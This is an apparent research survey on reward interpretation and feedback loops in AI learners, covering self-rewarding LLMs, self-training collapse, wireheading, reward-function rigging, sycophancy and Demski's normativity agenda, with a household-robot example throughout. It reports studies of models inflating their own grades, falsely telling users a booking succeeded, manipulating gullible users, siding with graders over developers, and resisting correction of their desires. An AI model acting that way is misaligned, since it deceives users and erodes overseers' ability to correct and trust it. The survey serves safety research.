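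Much of this loop was still fixed, including the scoring instructions. When the researchers tried different instructions with a model that had not been trained on examples of judging, its agreement with people fell from 65.1% to 26.6%. Both sets of instructions used a five-point scale, but the new ones described levels of quality instead of adding up points. Poor instructions could have given the same loop a much worse start.

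#### Training the judge as well

*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (Wu et al., 2024) added training for the judge. The model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, wrote seven answers to each instruction and judged each answer 11 times. The researchers then picked the answers whose judgements varied most. For each of these, the model acted as a *meta-judge*, comparing pairs of judgements and deciding which was more accurate. The researchers then used DPO to train the model to produce the preferred judgements as well as the preferred answers.

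This is the regress described at the start, with a judge grading answers and a meta-judge grading those judgements. Wu and colleagues ended it by using the same model at every level, without training the meta-judge separately.

After four rounds, the model's length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 Turbo had risen from 22.9% to 39.4%. Self-rewarding without judge training reached 35.5%. Both methods chose the shorter answer when scores were close, which stopped answers from getting much longer.

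The evidence that the model became a better judge is weaker. In one test, each model picked the best and worst of seven answers, and the researchers checked whether GPT-4 agreed. Ignoring ties, GPT-4 agreed with the meta-rewarding model 79.3% of the time and with the model without judge training 78.4% of the time. The gap was larger for pairs that GPT-4 had already ranked, at 59.5% against 53.1%. Agreement with people rose at first, but the improvement did not last.

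Meanwhile, the judge's average score rose from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of 5. When two judgements gave different scores, the meta-judge preferred the higher one 63% of the time in the first round and 98% in the second. A uniform rise in scores would have done no harm, but scores are capped at 5, so they bunch near the limit and the judge can no longer separate good answers from very good ones. The researchers trained the judge only in the first two rounds and say bias in the meta-judge prevented further improvement in the third.

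### Training on the majority answer

A model can also grade itself without giving scores. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) had a model solve each mathematics problem 32 times, treated the most common answer as correct, and rewarded every solution that reached it. This can work because a model's most common answer is right more often than a single attempt.

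On two sets of problems, the model improved about as much as one trained on the true answers. On a harder set, DAPO, it kept pace at first and peaked after 400 to 600 training steps, at about 75% of the other model's final performance. Then its accuracy collapsed while its reward suddenly increased. It was writing nearly random text followed by the same final answer for every problem.

The reward encourages this behaviour, because a model that always gives the same answer always agrees with itself. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) makes a similar point about a single problem. Suppose a model answers 12 half the time, 14 three times in ten, and another answer the rest of the time. Among 32 attempts, 12 will usually be the most common answer, so training makes it even more likely. In the paper's analysis, the probability of the most likely answer approaches 1, whether or not it is right.

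*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyses a related method in which an answer's reward is the logarithm of the probability the model gives it. If one answer is twice as likely as another, their rewards differ by the logarithm of 2. Suppose each round of training adds the current difference in rewards to the log-odds between the two answers. The first answer will then be 4 times as likely as the second after one round and 16 times as likely after two. Training therefore makes the model favour its likelier answers even more, which helps only if good answers were already likelier than bad ones.

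#### When wrong labels cancel out

Training on majority answers can correct a model's answers to problems it usually gets wrong, so it does more than strengthen existing answers. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, found 66 difficult problems on which a model's majority answer was wrong before training. After 20 steps of training on majority answers to other problems, the majority answer was correct on 13 of the 66. Only 4.4% of the problems that had started with a correct majority answer lost it.

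The researchers explain this by the combined effect of many problems. Each training step combines the updates from a large batch, and all problems share the same parameters. In their measurements, a problem's own label usually accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's answer to it. Even for problems with wrong labels, the combined update made the right answer more likely 82% of the time.

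Wrong labels do little harm if their effects point in different directions. Suppose a right answer should earn r = 1 and a wrong one r = 0, but each reward flips with probability e. The average reward is then

(1 − e)r + e(1 − r) = e + (1 − 2e)r

At e = 0.3, right answers earn 0.7 on average and wrong ones earn 0.3. Both averages include the same added e, so the learner still moves in the right direction, but its average update is only 40% as large as it would be at e = 0.

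Reward errors that follow a rule do not cancel out. Wilson and colleagues compared flipping rewards at random with flipping those of the longest right answers and the shortest wrong ones. They measured the direction of the update with a cosine, which is 1 for the correct direction, 0 for an unrelated one and −1 for the opposite. With 20% of the rewards flipped, the cosine stayed at about 1 for random flips but fell to 0.29 for flips by length. With 31% flipped by length, it was −0.13, so training pushed the model slightly the wrong way. Majority voting behaved like the random flips.

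A household robot could probably still learn if it misheard one remark in five at random. If it hears all sarcasm as praise, its interpreter will learn the same error from many examples, and more examples won't correct it.

These findings are compatible with the collapse. Wilson and colleagues trained for 20 steps on 256 problems each, or 5,120 in all. Shafayat and colleagues used 16 problems per step, and their model peaked after about 6,400 to 9,600 problems. The models and settings differ, but Wilson and colleagues may have stopped before a collapse could begin. They also found that errors from successive steps added up slightly faster than random errors would. On a standard test, training on majority answers raised the accuracy of the majority vote from 74.7% to 77.2%, while training on true answers raised it to 84.5%.

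#### Warning signs and remedies

A rising reward is poor evidence of learning, even when the labels are correct. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained models on eight problems with true answers and counted the steps until the reward came within 1% of its peak. A small Qwen model that had already been trained on a lot of mathematics took 302 steps and gained 30 percentage points on a separate test. A Llama model took 55 steps but gained 11 points, because it had mostly memorised the eight answers. With more training data, Llama's reward also rose about as fast when most of the labels were wrong as when all of them were right.

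Shafayat and colleagues tried three ways to prevent collapse. First, they could stop training near its peak by checking the model on the 1% of DAPO problems whose true answers they had set aside. Second, they could delay the collapse by training on only the easiest third of the problems, which they could identify without true answers by finding where the model's answers agreed with each other most often. Third, they took the majority answers from a frozen copy of the original model, which made training more stable and gave similar performance.

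Wilson and colleagues' results were less favorable to frozen labels, which were nearly as accurate as labels from the current model but gave much less of the correct update. They measured the direction of individual updates, whereas the other study measured final performance. A frozen copy may slow learning but still be worth using if it prevents a collapse.

Another approach is to make agreement harder to fake. *Co-rewarding* (2025) uses a model's answers to both a question and a rephrased version of it. The accuracy of the majority answers stayed stable, but it fell sharply with ordinary majority voting. Rephrasing should expose mistakes that depend on wording, but a model that misunderstands the idea may give the same wrong answer to both versions.

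### When the grade is the reward

In the self-rewarding loop, a model does not earn more for giving itself a higher score, because the scores only rank its answers. Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, tested what happens when it does. *Wireheading* means controlling the measurement of reward and ignoring the task. The researchers trained two models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on single-digit arithmetic, judging whether film reviews were positive, and one-sentence summaries of news articles. They compared three arrangements:

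- An outside measure supplied the reward, and the model gave no grade.
- The model graded its answer, but the reward still came from the outside measure.
- The model's own grade was its reward.

When the Llama model's own grade was its reward, its reward for summaries rose to about 0.95 while its measured accuracy was about 0.05. With outside rewards, both were about 0.20. The average grade exceeded accuracy by about 0.92 for summaries, compared with 0.20 for film reviews. People can disagree more about what makes a good summary, which leaves more room for inflated grades.

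A learner that grades itself gets more reward by inflating its grades. Suppose the highest grade is 1 and an honest grade averages at most r, which is below 1. If a reward one step later counts g times as much, always giving a 1 earns a total of 1/(1 − g). Grading honestly once and inflating afterwards earns at most r + g/(1 − g). That is at least 1 − r less, however much the learner values future reward.

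Separating grades from rewards removed most of the inflation. On summaries, the grades still exceeded accuracy by about 0.55, which the researchers call overconfidence. Some of this gap may come from the accuracy measure, which scored summaries by how many words they shared with a reference, even though a good summary can use different words.

Inflation did not always replace learning, since the Mistral model reached 75% accuracy in arithmetic while giving itself inflated grades. Today's much larger models may behave differently from models of this size, and could anticipate how people will use the grades they give themselves. A model with a separate grader can still influence its grade by learning to please that grader.

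### Checks that a model writes for itself

On long tasks, a model may get reliable feedback only at the end. One proposal is to let it write small programs that check its progress and reward it after each step. The model could write a check that rewards every step, so each check is scored by whether the steps it rewards lead to later success on a test the model does not control.

Suppose the final test of a folded shirt is whether it comes out of the drawer without creases, which happens 60% of the time. The robot writes two checks. The first approves a fold if the collar is flat, which is true of half its folds. The approved folds pass the drawer test 90% of the time, compared with 30% for the rest. The second check approves every fold, and 60% of them pass. Training keeps the collar check because it predicts success, and discards the other because it provides no information.

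Rare but reliable results can train frequent rewards in this way. A good set of checks might also discourage cheating early. If the robot hides a crease underneath a shirt, the drawer test will fail, and training will favour checks of the underside. This only works if the consequences of cheating appear before the final test ends, so the test would miss creases that appear a week later.

The main objection is that values often have no equivalent of the drawer test. A camera can detect a crease, but no simple program can tell whether a joke was kind or whether "nice work" was sincere. The robot could wait to see whether its owner seems happier the next day, but something would have to interpret the owner's mood, and the regress would start again. The owner's later behaviour can still provide some evidence. An owner who says "nice work" and then refolds the shirt probably wasn't impressed.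 But this kind of evidence is much less useful for deciding whether a remark was tactful.

### AI judges with written principles

When no program can check the result, developers can write down their criteria and have a language model apply them. Anthropic introduced a well-known version, Constitutional AI, in 2022. As Yuan and colleagues describe it, a language model gives feedback on answers and revises them, and developers use the resulting data to train a separate reward model. They then keep this reward model fixed while using it to train the final model.

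An AI judge replaces many human ratings, but people still choose the principles, the model that applies them and how its verdicts become training signals. Developers can revise all of these between training runs. The principles are written in ordinary language, so the judge has to interpret them. *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models* (2026) warns that AI judges can favour models similar to themselves and sometimes apply criteria they weren't given.

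*Emergent Alignment* (Kolář, 2026) uses a single question as the principle: "Is my motive, reasoning, and result ethical?" Kolář applied it to the known problem that training a model to cheat at programming tasks can make it behave unethically in other areas. During this training, a frozen copy of the original model judged the trained model's outputs. When the copy found an output unethical, the method generated a better alternative and trained the model to prefer it.

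A larger model then scored the trained model's answers to 24 ordinary questions. The answers averaged 91 out of 100, compared with 90 for a method that adjusts a model's internal activity, 87 for Constitutional AI, and 85 with no added protection, so the advantage over the best alternative was small. The model became just as good at the cheating task as it would have without the judge.

Kolář got similar results when the question used Asimov's laws of robotics, "what would Jesus do?" or the standard of a reasonable, law-abiding person. The results probably depended mostly on what the frozen model had already learned about ethics, and the question only prompted it to apply that. But the wording of the scoring instructions made a large difference for Yuan and colleagues, who needed their judge to rank good answers and not just detect bad ones.

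Kolář argues by induction that if the original model is ethical, each stronger model trained this way will be too. This holds only if every judge recognises unethical behaviour in the model that follows it. In one of his tests, the judge detected a model with hidden bad behaviour only after something triggered that behaviour. Even if a frozen judge's standards stay the same, the model it judges can develop kinds of misbehaviour that the judge doesn't recognise.

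### Choosing between frozen, corrected and self-updated interpreters

A designer can freeze the interpreter, correct it from time to time or let it update itself. These approaches fail in different ways.

| Interpreter | Main gain | Signs of failure | Remedies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | Taught behaviour continues without feedback, and the interpreter cannot inflate its own scores | Reward rises while real results get worse, or several reward models disagree | Act cautiously on unfamiliar inputs, and collect new feedback |
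| Periodically corrected | It can follow changes in what people mean | Errors build up between corrections, or some kinds of remark never get corrected | Correct more often, and include a random sample of remarks |
| Fully self-updated | It can improve for a while without new labels | Scores bunch at the top, answers become longer or more alike, or reward suddenly jumps | Stop early, take labels from an older copy, and keep the model's own grade from becoming its reward |

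In the toy interpreter, the choice affects the time between corrections. If the true worth of "nice work" again rises by 0.001 per encounter, and the designer will accept an error of up to 0.2, a frozen interpreter needs correcting after 200 encounters.

If the interpreter instead updates itself between corrections, with a step size of 0.1 and an inflation of 0.05, its score rises by 0.005 per encounter, 0.004 faster than the true worth. The error reaches 0.2 after only 50 encounters, so the designer would do better to freeze the interpreter between corrections. Updating helps only when the interpreter's own judgements contain useful information, as the majority answers did early in training. Even then, outside correction has to outweigh any inflation that grows with the score.

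A fully self-updated system still needs some outside labels so that people can tell when to stop it. Shafayat and colleagues set aside 1% of DAPO, or about 174 problems. If a model solves half of them, the standard error of its measured accuracy is about 4 percentage points, so people could notice a collapse but not a slow decline of 2 points. Halving the standard error would take about 700 labelled problems or, for a robot that learns from praise, about 700 remarks whose meaning the owner has confirmed.

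## When the learner can influence the feedback that trains it

The owner who confirms what 700 remarks meant also lives with the robot, so the robot can influence what the owner says. Inflation in the toy calculation raised scores by accident, and some self-grading models raised their own grades. A robot that depends on a person for its reward can get a similar result by changing the person. If it does this to get a reward function that is easier to satisfy, it is *rigging* the learning process.

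### Steering towards the easier goal

Suppose the robot does not know whether its owner wants shirts folded quickly (goal A) or without a single crease (goal B). Quick folding is easier, so the robot can earn 10 points under goal A but only 1 under goal B. If it asks on a quiet evening, the owner chooses each goal half the time, and the robot earns 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 1 = 5.5 points on average. If it asks while the owner is running for a train, the owner always says "just get them folded", which means goal A. The robot then earns 10 points, although it folds no better and the owner may have wanted goal B.

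*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) analyses agents that learn a reward function while pursuing it. In its model, a learning process assigns probabilities to the possible reward functions based on the agent's complete history of actions and observations. The agent counts its points under whichever function it ends up learning, which is why asking the hurried question raises its score.

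They call a learning process *unriggable* if the expected reward function is the same whatever the agent does. The expected reward function is the average of the possible reward functions, weighted by the probability of learning each. If the robot asks on a quiet evening, this average is half A and half B, but if it asks the hurried question, the average is all A. The robot can change the expected reward function by choosing when to ask, so this process is riggable.

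A process is *uninfluenceable* if some fact about the world determines the right reward function, and the agent's observations only update its beliefs about that fact. For example, the owner may have written the goal in a notebook before buying the robot. Every uninfluenceable process is also unriggable, because an agent can't expect honest evidence about a fixed fact to move its beliefs in a chosen direction. If the robot is 50% sure that the notebook contains goal A, reading it will change that to 100% or 0%, but the average over the two equally likely outcomes is still 50%.

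The reverse does not hold. In the researchers' example, a child asks one parent whether to pursue banking (worth 10) or medicine (worth 1) and adopts the answer. Every row below uses the same learning rule, and only the parents' likely answers differ.

| What the parents would say | Unriggable? | Uninfluenceable? |
|---|---|---|
| They agree, and either career is equally likely | Yes | Yes |
| Each is equally likely to name either career, independently of the other | Yes | No |
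| The mother will say banker and the father doctor | No | No |

In the middle row, the child can't improve the odds of hearing "banker". But when the parents disagree, the choice of parent decides the career, so the child isn't discovering an already settled fact.

An agent can still exploit an unriggable process. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and it earns 1 point if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can swap the rewards, so that it earns the point if its opponent wins. Either way, it has a 50% chance of ending up with a reward for a white win, so the process is unriggable. But losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the agent will swap.

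Armstrong and colleagues prove that every unriggable process has an uninfluenceable counterpart with the same expected reward function after every history, provided the set of possible worlds is large enough. The two lead to the same best behaviour. But the "fact" the counterpart learns about may be strange. For the middle row, that fact could be that if both parents would answer "banker", the right reward is 1.5 times the banker's reward minus half the doctor's. The equivalence is useful in proofs, but it doesn't make an unriggable process safe.

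### Why a rigging agent may accept a sure loss

A riggable process can make an agent choose something that is worse under every goal it might learn. Suppose the relaxed owner would certainly ask for goal B, and the robot loses 1 point under either goal if it catches the owner at the door.

| When the robot asks | Points under A | Points under B | Goal it learns | Points it counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
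| At the door | 9 | 0 | A | 9 |
| In the evening | 10 | 1 | B | 1 |

Asking in the evening is better by one point under both goals. The robot still asks at the door, because it compares 9 points under A with 1 point under B.

Armstrong and colleagues prove that a process is riggable exactly when some relabelling of its rewards would lead the agent into such a loss. A relabelling changes how many points each reward function gives, but not how the agent learns which function applies. If a process is riggable, there must be a last moment at which two actions, a and b, lead to different expected reward functions, R₁ and R₂. The proof chooses new points so that every function gives one point less after a than after b:

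- R₁ gives 1 after a and 2 after b.
- R₂ gives −1 after a and 0 after b.
- Every function gives 0 after any other action.

Choosing a leads to R₁ and earns 1, while choosing b leads to R₂ and earns 0. The agent therefore chooses a, although every reward function scores b higher. This can't happen in an unriggable process, where both actions lead to the same expected reward function. If every possible function scores b higher, so does their average, and the agent chooses b.

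The researchers also simulated the career example on a small grid, with money worth 10 points to a banker, a stethoscope worth 1 point to a doctor, and a penalty of 0.1 points per step. When the mother was certain to say "banker", the best plan was to go straight to the money, which scored 9.9. The rigging agent scored 9.5 because it visited her first, since its goal would be set only when it heard her answer. When both parents would have said "doctor", the agent asked neither. It left its goal undecided, took the money and counted this as 4.9 points, although the same actions scored −0.1 on the doctor's goal.

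A household might not notice this second kind of rigging, because the robot does nothing to anyone. It simply never asks about creases.

### Three ways to rig praise

A robot could *flatter* its owner before asking about the shirts. If compliments raise the chance of hearing "those are fine" from 50% to 80%, the robot's average rises from 5.5 to 8.2 points. It could also *choose a lenient teacher*. If it showed its work to a teenager who approves of quick folding 90% of the time, it would average 9.1 points.

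The robot could also change the owner's standards. If the folding gets slightly worse each month, the owner may get used to it and remain sincerely satisfied. Fresh judgements from the owner would not reveal a problem, because they would agree with the robot's interpreter. An assessor would have to compare them with the owner's old judgements, or with those of someone who has never lived with the robot.

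Flattery is rigging when it makes the owner teach the robot a lower standard. A robot that compliments its owner to hear "nice work" straight away is instead exploiting the interpreter it already has. Experiments with language models mostly show exploitation, because developers usually keep the reward function fixed during a training run.

### Flattery in models trained on approval

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one task, the model tried to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed and the user couldn't see the failure. Users disliked hearing about the error, so the model learned to say that the booking had worked, or to talk the user out of the trip.

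In another task, users described problems such as a temptation to take drugs. Some rewarded encouragement and others rewarded sound advice. Even when only 2% of users rewarded encouragement, the model learned to recognise and encourage them, while giving the rest sound advice. The researchers had written hints of gullibility into these users' descriptions, which probably made them easier to recognise than real people would be. But the result shows how an average over all users can look fine while a few receive dangerous advice.

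*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes a milder case in a real product, an April 2025 update to GPT-4o that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but users in a small trial seemed to like it, so OpenAI released the update. It began withdrawing it within days.

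Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, explain when training on a learned reward increases *sycophancy*, which they define as agreeing with a user's false belief. As with the spreading traits that Soubki and colleagues measured, it depends on a covariance, here between agreement and reward. Suppose a model agrees with a false claim in 20% of its answers, agreeing earns 1 point more than correcting, and training multiplies each answer's probability by e^reward before rescaling. Agreement then rises to

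0.2e / (0.2e + 0.8) = 40%

To measure how often rewards favor agreement, the researchers took questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer, and had public reward models score 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user for each question. The agreeing replies scored higher on average for about 30–40% of the questions. Selecting the highest-scoring of several replies increased sycophancy on those questions and reduced it on the others.

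They also suggest, but don't test, that the problem is worse when the person who asks a question also judges the answer, because people tend to prefer answers that match their own beliefs. This is normal in a household. For example, an owner who mistakenly believes that hot water is good for wool would also be the one judging how the robot does the laundry.

#### Evidence that approval is not the main cause

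Two recent studies suggest that human approval explains less of the flattery in language models than many researchers had assumed. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, found that people preferred the more agreeable answer more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points in three collections of human judgements. The gap was often largest where agreement was appropriate, such as when the user was right.

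Some results differ widely from these averages. For mistaken claims about morals or relationships, the figure was +23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, where users vote on answers in their own conversations, and −2.3 in a collection designed to study diverse values across five countries. This fits the idea that people judge answers to their own questions more leniently, although the collections differ in many other ways. Across 14 models, adding a matching profile of the user just before a question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 points. A robot that knows its owner well may therefore flatter more, even without further training.

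In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three open models after each stage of training, using three measures of sycophancy. Before preference training, the models already showed at least 92% of the sycophancy they showed after it. Preference training raised sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average in those four. One of the measures was the ELEPHANT benchmark. In an earlier test on that benchmark, 11 models supported whichever side the user took in 48% of moral conflicts, according to *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026).

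These models learned from comparisons that people or other models had already made, so they couldn't influence a judge during training. The results show that a model can pick up flattery from the text it imitates, but they don't cover a model that keeps learning from the people it talks to, which Williams and colleagues simulated. A household robot might flatter from the start and then learn which compliments work on its owner.

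### Models that side with their grader

A model that does what its grader rewards may behave exactly like one that does what its developers want, as long as the grader and developers want the same thing. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) distinguished the two by training one copy of a model on invented documents, such as news articles and memos, in which the grader prefers one thing and the developers another. They trained a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed. If the copies behave differently, the difference shows whose preference the model follows.

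The researchers applied this to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run without safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool that it needed to finish its task.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise if the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise if the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
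| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. In tests of programming style, the later versions also sided more with the grader against users, developers and the law, but their choices changed little in conflicts that did not involve the grader. The trend was clear in two of the four main tests but weaker or mixed in the other two. Training a different model to cheat on its tests had a similar effect, raising its average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 points.

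None of these models could change what the grader rewarded, so the study does not show rigging. But a learner that follows its grader over its developers would benefit from a more lenient grader. It would also be honest only while it believed that honesty was rewarded, so such a household robot could behave well for years and then change when it noticed that nobody checked part of its work.

### Treating feedback as evidence about a fixed fact

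A designer can make rigging pointless by having the robot treat praise as evidence about what its owner wants. Suppose the robot thinks goals A and B are equally likely. An owner who hasn't been flattered says "those are fine" 90% of the time if A is right and 10% of the time if B is right. The robot becomes 90% sure of A when it hears the remark.

A flattered owner makes the remark 95% of the time if A is right and 90% of the time if B is. A robot that knows this is only 0.95/(0.95 + 0.90) = 51% sure of A after hearing the remark. Flattery makes the remark almost worthless as evidence, so the robot gains nothing by flattering the owner.

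The result depends on those percentages. If the interpreter wrongly assumes that flattery has no effect, it assigns A a 90% probability whenever the owner makes the remark, which now happens 92.5% of the time. The probability it assigns to A averages 84%, and the robot credits itself with about 8.6 points, compared with 5.5 for asking honestly. The designer therefore has to know in advance how the owner responds to compliments, bad moods and tiredness. If the robot learns this from the owner instead, it may be able to influence what it learns, and the same problem arises again.

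Armstrong and colleagues propose using a counterfactual question. An agent told to maximise the reward that someone will write in an envelope in an hour has an incentive to write the reward itself. If the instruction refers instead to what the person *would have written* had nobody switched the agent on, tampering with the envelope achieves nothing. For the household robot, the equivalent instruction is "fold the way I would have asked you to if you had never spoken to me". Nobody can observe what the person would have asked, so the robot has to estimate it, and the estimate could be poor after ten years of living together. The designer must also decide which imagined situation counts, as the researchers did in the career simulation when they made the mother's answer the correct one.

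This kind of protection makes later correction harder. Armstrong and colleagues warn that if people can modify a learning process while it runs, it will almost certainly be riggable. A family that wants to be able to change its mind at any time therefore has to accept some risk that the robot will influence what it decides.

A narrower remedy is to penalise agreement directly. Shapira and colleagues calculate the smallest penalty that stops training from increasing sycophancy. In the example above, it is 1 point for each answer that agrees with a false claim, which brings agreement back down from 40% to 20%. The penalty requires a detector that recognises agreement, including when a model only implies it, and a way of knowing which claims are false. Training may then favour answers that flatter without triggering the detector. Williams and colleagues used another language model to filter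 out harmful conversations before training. The filter helped in some tasks, but in others the model being trained learned subtler manipulation.

### Fitting the reward too closely or too loosely

A designer can also limit how far the reward changes what the robot wants. Byrnes (2025), in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, uses "sculpting" for the process that adjusts a learner's desires, or value function, to match its reward. He sees dangers in both too much and too little sculpting.

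If training sculpts the learner's desires too much, they also come to match the errors in the reward. This is how a powerful AI could end up extorting good feedback, or a robot could end up hiding its badly folded shirts.

Stopping the updates early prevents this only if the robot learns the intended desire first. Byrnes expects a learner to pick up "don't get caught misleading people" before "don't mislead people", because people's annoyance follows directly from catching the learner. If so, stopping at any point would preserve the wrong desire.

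With too little sculpting, the result depends on accidents of timing. If two identical robots stop updating after a month, one might keep hiding crumpled shirts for good because it happened to push one to the back of a drawer in the first week and heard "nice work".

Byrnes considers a different problem more serious. Desires refer to concepts such as "what my owner wants", and these can become ambiguous in new situations. Suppose the owner develops dementia and now praises every shirt, including ones they would once have sent back. "What my owner wants" could mean what they say today or what they asked for over the previous ten years. Byrnes thinks a person would work through such a case by repeatedly consulting their social instincts, while a learner with frozen desires might have nothing comparable to consult.

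One reader replied that language models already reason sensibly about unfamiliar moral questions, and that much of human morality comes from culture, which models can learn. Byrnes answers this kind of objection by saying that those questions are less unfamiliar than they seem, because the internet is full of science fiction and people's reactions to it. To settle the disagreement, researchers would need cases with no precedent in the training data, and these are hard to construct.

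Learners may also limit their own updates, as people do when they refuse an addictive drug. Byrnes expects advanced AI to protect its desires in similar ways by default. Armstrong and colleagues describe an agent with the opposite motive. It scores itself by its future goal, so it looks for a teacher who will set an easy one. An agent that judges the future by its present goal will instead avoid any teacher who might change that goal. Whether this caution is good depends on the goal, since it could keep a prankster from making a robot dishonest but also keep the robot's owner from correcting its bad habits.

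Byrnes offers no solution, though he prefers selective limits to a complete stop. The robot could, for example, learn from praise only when its owner has just inspected the shirt. That would exclude praise from people who haven't looked at the shirt, but not from people the robot has flattered.

### When influence is legitimate

Children constantly influence the people who teach them. A baby's crying shows its parents what it needs, and an older child who asks "why?" may expose a rule that makes no sense. A child may also scream until a tired parent gives in. Questioning and screaming can both get the child an easier rule, so we can't tell good influence from bad just by which way the rule changed.

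The strict definition of an uninfluenceable process would treat a good question and screaming alike if the fact to be learned is the rule the parent had in mind that morning. It would separate them if the fact is the rule the parent would choose after hearing the relevant reasons, because a good question helps to reveal that rule, while screaming only changes what the parent says. Similarly, the robot could fold one shirt each way, say how long each took and let its owner choose. The owner might decide that creases don't matter, and the robot would have an easier job without having rigged anything. But using this second kind of fact requires the designer to specify which reasons are relevant and how much thought is enough, and people disagree about both.

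The same problem arises in studies of flattery. Bhattacharjee and colleagues count agreement as sycophantic only when a claim needed correction, so they have to judge the claim as well as the answer. Their automated grader matched the majority of human judges on about 92% of examples. Judging whether a robot persuaded its owner fairly is probably harder, because it depends on what the owner would have thought without the robot's persuasion.

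An assessor can avoid part of this difficulty by changing which goal is easier, as the relabelling does in the proof. Suppose the robot gets a steam press, so that crease-free shirts are now worth 10 points to it and quick folding only 1. A robot that wants to know what its owner thinks should still ask in the evening and show both shirts. If it used to ask at the door and now waits for the owner's most critical relative to visit, it was choosing when and whom to ask to get the answer it wanted. The test could fail if the robot recognises it. Højmark and colleagues describe models that noticed they had to choose between the user and the grader, assumed this was a test, and sided with the user because they expected that answer to score well.

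## Leaving every level open to correction

Every method so far keeps something fixed: a reward model's loss function, the face and voice detectors of Byrnes's predictors, or an outer loop's measure of success. The learner cannot correct errors in the fixed part. If a hardwired detector counts every smile as pleasure, the household robot's interpreter will learn that polite smiles are praise, however long it trains.

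Abram Demski, an AI safety researcher, proposed an alternative in *Learning Normativity* (2020). He wants a system in which people can correct every part, including the parts that process corrections. The proposal is a research agenda with a partial design, and he describes several ways the design fails.

### Learning without a gold standard

Demski uses *normativity* to mean correct behaviour, roughly what people mean by "should". His main example is language. Children learn English from people who make mistakes, and the grammar rules they learn at school have exceptions. Neither common usage nor the rules define correct English, yet nearly everyone learns it, and some people come to write better than their teachers.

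Demski thinks correct behaviour has no *gold standard*, the statisticians' term for a measurement they treat as the truth. Without one, any piece of feedback could be wrong, and nobody can write a loss function that a system could safely trust completely. Letting the robot learn what the owner values only moves the loss function problem up a level, as in the regress that Batali and Grundy described. Demski thinks each such step gains something but leaves something new to specify, so he wants the system to learn at every level.

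| Level | What the robot learns | A correction at this level |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | How to fold | "This collar is creased" |
| 2 | What the owner values | "I care more about speed than creases" |
| 3 | How to find out what the owner values | "Don't mistake my politeness for approval" |
| 4 | How to improve the methods at level 3 | "Try a new reading of my remarks on old ones first" |

The table could be extended indefinitely. Three researchers who reviewed the agenda in 2021, Jérémy, Adam Shimi and Joe Collman, doubted that language was a good example, because journalism and fiction have different norms and no single ideal covers both. Households have the same problem. If one parent wants shirts folded flat and the other wants them rolled, the robot can learn both preferences, but there may be no correct fold for it to discover.

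### Feedback that may turn out to be wrong

If any remark may be mistaken, the robot must be able to learn from it without treating it as certain. Demski compares two methods of giving *uncertain feedback*. In a Jeffrey update, the teacher says what the robot's final probability should be, such as 90%. With virtual evidence, the teacher says only how strong the evidence is.

Suppose "nice work" is nine times as likely after a good fold as after a bad one. A robot that thought the fold had a 50% chance of being good should now think 90%. A robot that had reasons to put the chance at 10% should move to 50%, because its odds go from 1:9 to 9:9. A Jeffrey update would take both robots to 90%, discarding the second robot's reasons for doubt. Virtual evidence is therefore easier to combine with what the robot already knows, but someone still has to specify the likelihood ratio, which is nine in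 this example.

*Reinterpretable feedback* lets the system revise that number later. Say the robot hears "nice work" three times about a new fold and treats the remarks as independent, so its odds go from 1:1 to 729:1. On Monday the owner explains, "I praised you last week to be polite, because my mother was visiting." If the owner would have said "nice work" about any fold, each remark has a strength of 1, and the odds should return to 1:1.

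The robot can do this only if it kept the remarks and a record of when it heard them. If it stored three rewards of +1 and discarded the recordings, it can't tell which rewards to take back. It should also learn a general rule, such as discounting praise when guests are present. Demski's example is a system that learns somebody's feedback is less reliable right before lunch. He also wants old feedback to remain usable when the system's concepts change. If the robot stops distinguishing shirts from blouses, it should not lose everything it learned from remarks about blouses.

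Methods that infer the meaning of unlabelled signals already do part of this, but the designer fixes the assumptions they rely on. Demski wants the system to be able to revise those assumptions too.

### Feedback on the reasoning

Praise for a well-folded shirt can't distinguish a robot that wants its owner to have wearable shirts from one that only wants praise. Demski argues that rewards alone can never rule out the hypothesis "good means whatever gets rewarded", because it predicts every reward correctly.

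*Process-level feedback* is feedback on how the robot reached its answer. The owner could say, "You showed the shirt to my son because he is lenient. Don't choose judges that way." People must see the robot's reasoning to give such feedback, and Demski lists this requirement as an unsolved obstacle.

Demski asks for *whole-process feedback*, which people can give on any part that changes the robot's behaviour. The obvious design, a supervisor that receives these objections and adjusts the rest of the robot, wouldn't allow this because nobody could object to how the supervisor reasons.

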